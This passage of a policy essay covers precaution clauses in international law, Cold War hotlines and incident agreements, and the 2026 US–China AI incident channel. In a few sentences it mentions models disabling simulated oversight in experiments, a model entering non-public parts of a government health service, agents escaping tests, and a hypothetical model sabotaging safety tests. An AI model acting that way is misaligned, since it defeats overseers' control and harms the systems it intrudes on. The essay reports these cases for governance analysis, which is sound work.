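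The court's order lasted less than a year. In August 2000 an arbitration panel decided that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the order. The countries returned to negotiations, and Japan gave up its unilateral programme. But reviews in 2006 suggested that large catches had gone unreported for many years, and Japan agreed to halve its quota. The stock began to recover after the fishery's members in 2011 adopted a fixed procedure for setting catch limits from scientific data.

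In 2011 the Tribunal's seabed chamber gave an advisory opinion on mining in the international seabed. A company needs a government sponsor to mine there, and the small Pacific state of Nauru wanted to know what it would be liable for if a company it sponsored caused damage. The chamber found that mining regulations had made Principle 15 a binding obligation. Even without those regulations, it said, a sponsoring government must take precautions where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The chamber also saw a "trend towards making this approach part of customary international law", which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty.

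This standard is useful because it falls between proof and speculation, but it binds only governments that accept the system. In 2025 a Canadian mining company applied to the United States for permission to mine the international seabed. The United States has never joined the law of the sea convention, which gives the chamber its authority.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, took a similar view in its climate opinion of July 2025. The judges unanimously found that states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate. They treated precaution as part of the care this duty requires, so governments cannot use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay prevention. But they used the principle to interpret other obligations and did not declare it an independent rule. The opinion is also a weak precedent for cases where experts disagree, because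 the court relied on Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports that no government seriously disputed. The opinion is advisory, and it is too soon to know whether it has changed what governments do.

### Which clauses changed behaviour

The clauses that had practical effects each covered a named activity, such as fishing a particular stock or importing a shipment of seeds, so governments could tell whether someone was complying. The climate clause is so broad that almost any policy is consistent with it.

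A duty to review also reassured exporters that a restriction could end, and Japan lost its testing rule because it had neglected this duty. But a review without a deadline can go on for years. In 2019 the EU was still negotiating quotas for hormone-free beef, 16 years after it had called most of its ban provisional. Governments that fear a permanent ban would have more reason to trust a fixed term, such as the 16 years in the Arctic agreement.

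A precaution clause also needs a working tribunal to apply it. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it. A government that loses before a panel can now often avoid a binding result by appealing to this body, which has no members. This has made Article 5.7 harder to enforce, though its wording is the same as it was in 1999.

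Copying Principle 15 into an AI treaty would probably change little, because a government that thinks catastrophe extremely unlikely could sign it and decide that no restriction was cost-effective. A stronger clause might suspend one activity for two years, such as letting AI systems improve their successors without human approval. It would also assign the research needed to judge the risk and name the body that would decide what happened next.

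Parties to such a clause would still have to agree on what evidence justified the suspension. The wide range of experts' estimates would not be enough under the test in *Japan–Apples*, because disagreement alone does not show that evidence is insufficient. The lack of any record of AI catastrophes and the secrecy of companies' tests would be better arguments that it is. The seabed chamber's standard of plausible indications would be easier to meet, and laboratory experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight could reasonably qualify.

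### Objections to precaution

Critics say the precautionary principle is too vague to guide anyone. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argued that its strong forms are also incoherent, because almost every choice carries some risk, including the choice to regulate. A government that bans a new drug to avoid side effects exposes patients to the disease. If uncertainty about harm is a reason to stop, it counts against the ban as much as against the drug, so the principle gives the government no basis for choosing between them.

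This is a serious objection to precaution as a general rule for making decisions, but it has less force against the clauses that governments have adopted. Under the Fish Stocks Agreement, for example, officials do not have to work out what caution means in the abstract, because they have already chosen the reference points and the response. Principle 15 can be criticized as vague, but it calls for cost-effective measures, which at least requires governments to consider what precaution would cost.

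Precaution can also do serious harm. Vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill young children, and Golden Rice is genetically modified to supply the vitamin. Philippine regulators approved the rice for commercial growing in 2021, but in 2024 a court revoked the permit, invoking the precautionary principle because of uncertainty about the rice's effects on health and the environment. If the rice is as safe as the regulators concluded, the delay may harm children who would have eaten it. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify a particular child the rice would have saved.

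Defenders of precaution reply that governments have more often acted too late than too early. In a 2013 European Environment Agency review, researchers examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and concluded that only four were. The researchers were sympathetic to precaution, and others might classify the cases differently. The count also leaves out useful products that companies never developed because they expected regulators to reject them.

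Exporters also suspect that governments use precaution as an excuse for protectionism. The hormones case only partly supports this suspicion. The first panel found that the EU had made arbitrary distinctions that amounted to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, but the Appellate Body overturned that finding in 1998. The EU had also banned its own farmers from using the hormones. It had too little evidence to justify the ban, but that does not show that its concern for consumers was insincere.

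Precaution has also done less to stop new technology than its critics feared. Farmers worldwide planted more than four times as much land with genetically modified crops in 2019 as in 2000, the year governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol. Countries that wanted the crops grew them, and many that didn't want them kept them out. That outcome was tolerable because the suspected harms were mostly local, but it would be much less satisfactory for a danger that could spread from one country to all the others.

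## Cold War hotlines, naval rules and notice of exercises

Governments can use a precaution clause only after they agree that an activity looks dangerous enough to restrict. Between 1963 and 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union signed seven agreements, including two with most of Europe, that restricted very little. Each government saw the other as the main threat to peace, and the agreements did not require either to change its mind. Both signed because neither would have benefited from a war that began with a malfunction, a collision or a misread exercise.

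All seven contained confidence-building measures. *The Stockholm Talks*, an American policy paper from January 1984, says the term has no generally accepted definition, but that such a measure must at least give useful information about a country's military intentions or activities. Another government can use this information to reassure itself that an exercise is routine, or to notice when something is wrong.

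A rough calculation shows why even a very distrustful government would want this information. Suppose that one large exercise in 1,000 is cover for an attack. Suppose also that governments announce 99% of genuine exercises but only 20% of the disguised ones, because an attacker wants surprise. The chance that an unannounced gathering of troops is an attack is then

(0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 7.4%,

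while for an announced one it is about 0.02%. The other side can relax about most exercises and watch the few that matter. But an attacker could also announce an exercise and lie about its purpose. If attackers gave notice as often as everyone else, the notice would be worthless, which is why the later agreements added observers and inspections.

### The hotline and the nuclear accidents agreement

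The US and Soviet governments had both seen the value of a direct communications link before the Cuban missile crisis, but the Soviet Union would not separate it from wider disarmament, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments signed a memorandum on the link on 20 June 1963, while their talks on a full nuclear test ban were still stalled over inspections.

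The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, required each government to keep the equipment on its own territory working at all times and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The link carried written messages by cable and radio. The Americans wanted to reserve it for emergencies, such as a military crisis that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy. Kennedy called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward". Neither side had to trust the other, since a leader could still disbelieve a message.

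The leaders first used the hotline in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Their messages made each side's intentions clearer, though those intentions were not always peaceful. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders seeing the aircraft might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

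The two governments added satellite circuits under a 1971 agreement and, under a 1984 agreement, fax machines that let leaders send maps and charts. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the hotline as still in force in January 2020. It reports that President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn President Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election, a danger nobody had in mind when the hotline was set up in 1963.

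In 1971 the two countries were negotiating limits on nuclear missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) but had not yet agreed on any. They gave the problem of accidents to separate working groups, which finished first. The State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* gives the official reasoning that a technical fault, a human error or a misinterpreted incident could start a nuclear war despite elaborate precautions. Both governments could accept this without agreeing on how many missiles each should have.

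Each government promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They agreed to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and about unidentified objects on their warning systems if these created a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to give advance notice of missile launches that went beyond their own territory in the other's direction. The safeguards promise was the weakest, because each government decided for itself what measures were necessary and the other could not check. There is little public evidence that this promise changed anything.

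### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s following, obstructing and sometimes bumping one another. Aircraft flew low over the other side's ships and pretended to attack them. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of an American aircraft carrier, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on board. The United States had proposed talks about such encounters two months earlier, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970.

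Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three reasons both sides came to want an agreement. First, the Soviet navy had grown rapidly, and in 1970 it held an exercise with more than 200 vessels. In such crowded waters, a clash between two ships could draw in others before political leaders could react. Second, Soviet ships had begun to spy on American forces much as the Americans spied on them, so both sides had something to lose from harassment. Third, relations between the two governments were improving. Redden and Saunders think the fear of escalation probably mattered most. A Soviet interpreter told the Americans privately that naval leaders worried about the maturity and ship-handling skills of some of their young captains.

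The Soviets wanted a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' forces, which would have restricted American surveillance, and the Americans refused. They settled on a general duty to stay far enough apart to avoid a collision. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to reach agreement because they treated the matter as practical and kept it away from political attention. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the text in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

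The rules concern things that a captain or pilot can see and do:

- Ships keep clear of the other side's formations and do not hinder ships that are launching aircraft or refuelling.
- Ships on surveillance stay at a safe distance and do not "embarrass" or endanger the ship they are watching.
- Nobody simulates an attack, launches objects towards a passing ship or shines a searchlight on its bridge.
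- Pilots approach with caution and do not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Ships that exercise with submerged submarines warn others nearby.

Ships also had to use agreed signals when they manoeuvred within sight of one another. The navies added codes for situations that another crew might misread, such as towing survey equipment or trying to free a grounded vessel. With these signals, a captain could explain a sudden turn without speaking the other's language. Each side normally gave three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger shipping or aircraft, such as firing missiles.

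When a captain thought a ship from the other side had broken a rule, the complaint went to the naval attaché at the other side's embassy, who was himself a naval officer. The navies met once a year to go through the incidents and decide whether to change their procedures. Their first meeting led to a 1973 protocol extending the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships. According to Khabarhub's review of David Winkler's history of the agreement, Winkler considers the attaché channel and the yearly meetings essential to the agreement's durability. Naval officers could discuss whether a ship's turn had been dangerous without having to defend their governments' foreign policy.

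The system had a hard test in 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the USS *Harlan County* went to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April, then two more incidents later that month. They complained to the Soviet attaché, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review. A legal adviser objected that the Soviets might call the postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review existed to deal with violations. The Americans went to Moscow in May as planned, where their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Americans did turn down the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital.

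### Incident counts before and after 1972

Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years of the US-Soviet agreement. In the autumn of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain, argues against a similar agreement with China, and so has no obvious motive to exaggerate this success.

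The count is still weak evidence on its own. It depends partly on what navies choose to complain about, and it had already dropped sharply from late 1968 to the end of 1969, before any agreement existed. Redden and Saunders attribute that drop partly to American statements of concern, but incidents increased again in 1970. The later improvement lasted much longer. In 1985, when relations had been poor for years, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

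Lehman also gave examples in 1983 of complaints changing behaviour. When the Americans noticed a new pattern of Soviet harassment, they raised it at the next yearly meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans changed their own procedures after the Soviets objected to the way American fighters joined up with their bombers. Lehman was defending his own navy's work, but his examples are more specific evidence than the totals because they link particular complaints to particular changes.

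### Notice of exercises in Europe

On land, each alliance feared that the other might use a large exercise to prepare a surprise attack. The Soviet Union had sought a European security conference since the 1950s, mainly to get the continent's post-war borders accepted, while Western governments insisted on including human rights. The 35 countries that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 also made a political promise, with no legal force, to announce large exercises in advance.

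At a new conference that opened in Stockholm in January 1984, the Soviet Union wanted broad declarations, such as pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. NATO refused because it relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter a larger conventional army, and it asked for detailed rules on exercises instead. This argument took up the first 18 months. The State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* records that a worthwhile result seemed possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union showed that it would accept inspections on its own territory.

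| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that required notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | Voluntary invitations | Compulsory invitations above 17,000 troops |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |
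| Very large exercises | No restriction | Above 40,000 troops, only if announced the year before; above 75,000, a year earlier still |

Under the Stockholm rules, a country that suspected an unannounced exercise could name an area and demand to inspect it. The host had to agree within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. They then had 48 hours to inspect the area on the ground, from the air or both. The host could dispute the reasons for the request, but the dispute could not delay the inspection. It could keep inspectors out of military installations and other sensitive places, but not out of whole areas where troops might gather. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep in its territory. American officers carried out the first inspection,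 near Minsk, in August 1987.

Western governments wanted so much detail because of how the Soviet Union had behaved under the Helsinki rules. *The Stockholm Talks* acknowledges that the Soviets had generally followed the letter of those rules, but says they restricted foreign observers to prepared stands, showed them staged manoeuvres and gave some of them defective binoculars. The Stockholm negotiators later gave observers and inspectors the right to bring their own. More seriously, the Soviet Union held some large exercises without proper notice during the Polish crisis of 1980–81, when it was pressing the Polish government to suppress the Solidarity trade union. The paper is openly hostile to the Soviet Union and finds no fault with Western compliance, so its account may be one-sided.

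Other countries can learn something when a government breaks a rule. If the Soviets normally announced large exercises, other countries could infer from an unannounced one near Poland that something unusual was happening. *The Stockholm Talks* lists interference with observers among the possible signs of an attack. For this purpose, governments need to follow the rules for routine exercises, but the rules do not need to stop a government that has decided to intimidate its neighbour.

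### Risk reduction centres and launch notices

President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, failed to agree on deep cuts in nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986, largely because of a dispute over Reagan's plan for space-based missile defence. Less than a year later, their governments agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The preamble to the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* states that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and that both sides wanted to reduce the risk of one starting through misinterpretation, miscalculation or accident.

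The centres pass routine notices between officials, so a government can report a missile test without involving its leader or using the hotline. The two countries later used them to exchange the information required by treaties limiting nuclear missiles. Much of the centres' value probably comes from this routine use, because staff who handle notices every week know that the equipment works and what a normal message looks like.

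At the Moscow summit in 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the area where it would land. Earlier agreements required notice of only some launches, as Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009) explains. The 1971 agreement, for example, did not cover a missile that stayed within the country that launched it. The governments still disagreed about missile defence and about how far to cut their arsenals, but neither wanted the other's radar operators to mistake a test for an attack.

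Notice also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from Norway and thought it might be an American missile. President Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

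### Able Archer and the Black Sea collisions

In November 1983, NATO headquarters staff held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to rehearse the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner two months earlier, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Some Soviet officials feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack, and Soviet commanders put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was, and some doubt that the top Soviet leaders were seriously alarmed.

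The hotline, the accidents agreement and the Helsinki rules were all in force, but none of them dealt with this problem. The Helsinki rules covered large numbers of troops on manoeuvres, whereas Able Archer mainly involved staff officers exchanging messages. The later Stockholm thresholds would probably have missed it for the same reason. Western leaders could not have used the hotline to clear up the misunderstanding, because they did not learn until afterwards how worried some Soviets had been.

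The naval rules failed in a different way on 12 February 1988, when two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* off Crimea. The Soviet Union claimed that foreign warships needed permission to enter its territorial sea, and the Americans had sailed in to challenge this claim. The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not apply there because it covered only the high seas, but wider coverage might not have helped, because both governments had accepted some risk of a collision to make a legal point. They resolved the legal dispute in September 1989, when the Soviet Union agreed that warships could pass through without notice or permission.

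Measures against accidents therefore work only if neither side wants to create danger. Redden and Saunders think this condition is missing where China harasses American surveillance ships near its coast, because China wants the risk of a collision to drive them away. The same weakness appeared in February 2022, when Russia had gathered troops around Ukraine. Ukraine invoked the successor to the Stockholm rules to demand an explanation, but Russia gave none. Russia's refusal was a warning sign, but the rules did not prevent the invasion later that month.

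### Do these measures create good relations or reflect them?

Sceptics can point out that governments agree on confidence-building measures when they already have some confidence. The accidents agreement, the naval rules and the Helsinki notices all came during the détente of the early 1970s. The next group came after Gorbachev took power in 1985. The governments signed hardly any new agreements in the tense years between, although they did agree to add fax to the hotline in July 1984, eight months after Able Archer. Even the 1963 hotline followed an improvement in relations after the Cuban crisis. On this view, incidents at sea might have declined during détente without any agreement.

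The timing suggests that better relations helped governments to sign, but the naval rules kept working when relations got worse. The yearly review continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, and Winkler describes the meetings of 1981, 1982 and 1983 as cordial, although the US Secretary of Defense forbade the delegation to travel overnight outside Moscow in 1982. By Lehman's account, incidents did not return to their old level when détente ended, which suggests that the agreement did more than reflect détente. The Helsinki rules were less reliable, since the Soviet Union broke them when it had a strong political reason to.

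The difference may be that the rules helped both navies avoid collisions every day, whatever their governments thought of each other. The Soviet navy also gained prestige as the only Soviet service with such a formal relationship with its American counterpart. Announcing an exercise, by contrast, helped other countries, and a government that wanted to frighten them had reason not to do it.

*The Stockholm Talks* makes a separate criticism, that such measures can distract governments from more important ones. It warned that the conference would draw attention away from Soviet human rights abuses and reduce the pressure for actual troop cuts, and that 35 countries, each with a veto, would adopt only the least meaningful measures. The Soviets at times called Western proposals a pretext for collecting military data. Both sides had a point, since the information could reassure governments and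 also help military planners. But the predicted distraction did not happen. Talks on cutting conventional forces opened in Vienna in March 1989, and the resulting 1990 treaty limited tanks, artillery and aircraft across Europe.

### What the parties could see and count

The more demanding rules depended on objects that are hard to hide. A division with 300 tanks shows up on satellite photographs, so other countries could check whether a government had announced it. They could also detect a missile launch on radar or notice a warship that came too close. Because troops and tanks can be counted, negotiators could set a threshold, such as 13,000 troops, without agreeing on whether an exercise was threatening.

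The agreements left out much of what governments could not observe or did not want to reveal. The naval rules did not cover submerged submarines, whose value depends on staying hidden, and American and Russian submarines collided in northern waters in 1992 and 1993. Military advantage also limited coverage. The United States relied on its navy to reach its allies, so it resisted Soviet proposals to extend the notice rules to independent naval exercises, even though ships are easy to count.

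Some measures do not require anything that can be counted. A hotline works for any subject because it only lets the parties ask questions. In June 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union also addressed a largely invisible problem, harmful interference with command networks, in the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations, 1990). According to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), a side that detects such interference may tell the other, which must quickly stop its own activities if it finds they are responsible. This is a useful model for faults in computer systems, including AI, but it relies on the party at fault to investigate itself and admit what it finds.

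### Durability and later agreements

The naval agreement has lasted well. Eleven other NATO countries eventually signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union, and American and Russian officers still held their yearly review in Moscow in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea. In 2021 Britain and Russia removed the word "manned" from theirs so that it would also cover drones. In *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), Winkler called two recent cases of dangerous Russian flying "rare hiccups" in 44 years. There have been more since, including one in March 2023, when a Russian fighter over the Black Sea dumped fuel on an American drone and then struck its propeller.

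The European rules did not last as well. Russia suspended its part in the treaty on conventional forces in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. By then the treaty had led to the destruction of tens of thousands of weapons, and some of its inspectors had learned to do inspections under the Stockholm rules. Those rules are the clearest example here of a modest measure that preceded a much stronger one. The end of the Cold War explains most of the progress from one to the other, but the lower thresholds and compulsory inspections of 1986 came before it, when both alliances were still fully armed.

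These measures are limited precedents for agreement without expert consensus. Nobody seriously disputed that nuclear war was possible or that it would be a disaster, because both sides had tested the weapons. The two governments did disagree about which of them was likely to start a war, and they could not know how likely an accidental one was. With AI, some governments and experts doubt that the catastrophe could happen. Sceptical governments might still agree to report a dangerous malfunction or answer a rival's urgent question, since they would lose very little by doing so if they turned out to be right.

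## The US–China dialogue and incident channel on AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Their leaders saw the danger differently. President Donald Trump had played down the need to slow AI development, while President Xi Jinping wanted AI to stay "always under human control". As with the Soviet–American hotline of 1963, neither side had to persuade the other of its view before they could agree. Two months later, neither government had said publicly what would count as an incident or who would answer an alert.

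### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

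Biden and Xi made more progress on a narrower subject when they affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had adopted a similar policy in 2022, so it gave up nothing, but China had not made this commitment before. Neither country can check whether the other is complying. The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both countries remain free to put AI into the warning systems that inform that decision.

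The Trump administration returned to the subject at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the economic talks with China, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

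On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system of incident alerts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American export controls on advanced chips. This kept the alerts separate from one of China's main grievances. China accepted within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

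On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

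Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. Trump's opening remarks were about trade, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz.

The September agreement also promised a separate exchange on AI in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held the exchange that month, so nobody can yet credit it with any agreed definitions or procedures.

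### Two texts with different names

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its account of the September agreement in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House published its own in a fact sheet, which Berkowitz (2026) quotes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

| | Chinese text | American text |
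|---|---|---|
| Name | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to AI | Risks and benefits related to SI |
| Next exchange | In November 2026 | By November |
| Channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |
| Terminology | No mention of a new term | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" |

The names may differ only because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, so an official who took the American text literally might exclude an accident with an ordinary AI agent. The Chinese text covers any AI incident, which could include a driverless taxi crash. Neither reading is sensible, and the two governments could rule out both with a one-sentence definition.

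Both texts commit the governments only to discussing AI's risks and benefits, and the Chinese text lists this commitment seventh of eight. China's summary omits model testing and human oversight, which Bessent expected to discuss, so these may be American hopes more than agreed topics. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, criticises one side for not publishing a clear agenda, which has left the United States to suggest many of the topics.

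The Chinese text also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". That agreement may turn out to be as important as the AI channel, since officers would probably need both lines of communication if an AI system caused a military scare.

### Trump and Xi on the danger

In September 2026, the month of the summit, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at 10%, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were slowing their companies' AI development. Trump saw no need to slow down, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). When Trump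 agreed to the alerts, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi also differed in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep it under human control.

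Xi's words do not show that he thinks catastrophe is likely. Almost any government can endorse human control, and Xi has not publicly offered to limit Chinese AI models in return for American limits. China also has a competitive reason to favour rules, because restrictions on the most advanced systems would constrain the leading country most. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead. This explanation is convenient for an American official, but it is plausible.

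The channel requires so little of either government that the leaders can agree to it without settling which of them is right about AI's risks. The governments can also accept it for different reasons. Washington can present it as protection against accidents and terrorists that leaves American companies free to compete, and Beijing can present it as a sign that the two powers manage AI as equals.

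### What would count as an incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, and the harm was apparently small. If the service had been Chinese, though, officials in Beijing might have seen the incident as an American intrusion into a government computer. Nobody outside the US and Chinese governments knows whether the channel would cover such a case.

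The strongest argument for the channel is that it could help prevent one country from mistaking a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack by the other. An AI agent that has escaped from a test and a hacker working for a foreign government can leave similar traces in a network. In aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety work, one Chinese expert warns of this risk. By alerting the other country quickly, the country where the agent escaped could explain what had happened and say when the activity would stop.

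The receiver of an alert would still have to decide whether to believe it, since a government caught spying could also blame a faulty AI model. An alert would be more convincing than a bare apology if it included facts the receiver could check, such as the addresses the agent was using, the accounts it had taken over and the time its operator would shut it down. But the sender would then reveal technical information, which may be why governments have been slow to say what an alert must contain.

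Bessent spoke of a serious incident involving a government's own models. His description also leaves unclear which government should send the alert if a Chinese model running on an American company's servers attacked a bank in Singapore.

Secrecy could also decide which incidents governments report. Suppose that *q* is the chance that a rival will notice an incident and mistake it for an attack, *L* is the harm the rival's response would do, and *S* is what a government loses by admitting the incident. A government that considers only its own interests will send an alert if

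*q* × *L* > *S*.

If an AI agent breaks into the rival's power grid, *q* and *L* are both high, so the government has good reason to report it. But if a model secretly sabotages safety tests inside its developer's laboratory, *q* is near zero because the rival almost certainly wouldn't notice. Reporting the sabotage would embarrass the government, might expose trade secrets, and would bring no benefit. Yet the sabotage might be much better evidence about loss of control than the break-in. A channel that doesn't define which incidents must be reported is therefore better suited to preventing a clash between the two countries than to warning either of them that AI is becoming harder to control. To get such warnings, they would have to agree on categories of incident that each must report even if the other could not have found out.

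### Who answers, how fast and what follows

Public statements do not identify the officials who would send or receive alerts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that could contribute, including the Treasury, the State Department, the National Security Agency and the AI testing centre CAISI. None of them is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding on their release or holding risk-reduction talks with China. Responsibility in China is also spread across several bodies, including its internet regulator, ministries, the security services and the army.

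The company that made the model will usually know about an incident first, and American officials can warn Beijing only after the company has told them. A fast line between the two governments would not help much if the company took weeks to discover, understand and report the problem. Each country would need its own rules on how quickly developers must report incidents, and Trump's reluctance to add guardrails makes strict American rules less likely.

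Bessent has said that alerts should be swift, but neither government has published a deadline or said what the receiver should do. The receiver might only have to acknowledge the message, or it might be expected not to retaliate while the sender investigates. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

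Officials may have settled some of these details privately. Governments have good reason not to publish a contact list or the exact threshold for an alert, because an attacker could exploit either. But they could safely announce that the channel was working and that they had tested it, and a public test would be some evidence that the channel exists beyond the announcement.

### Calls that went unanswered

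The United States and China have had crisis lines since 1998, when they set up a telephone link between their leaders. A year later, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States called the bombing a mistake, but President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and the American embassy spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who did not return its calls.

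The defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008, but it worked no better in some later crises. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior official for Asia, complained that the hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several regular military talks, including meetings on safety at sea. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin.

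Chinese officials have had reasons for not answering American crisis calls. They blame the danger on American patrols near their coast, and some compare crisis lines to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. Refusing to talk also lets Beijing show its anger without using force. And a Chinese officer who answers may have no authority to say anything until the Communist Party's leaders decide on a position.

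Military communication between the two countries has sometimes worked. In October 2020, American intelligence indicated that China feared a US attack in the last weeks before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. They spoke again in January 2021, after rioters stormed the US Capitol. Both calls went through at times when China had no collision or bombing to protest. Interrupted military talks also resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

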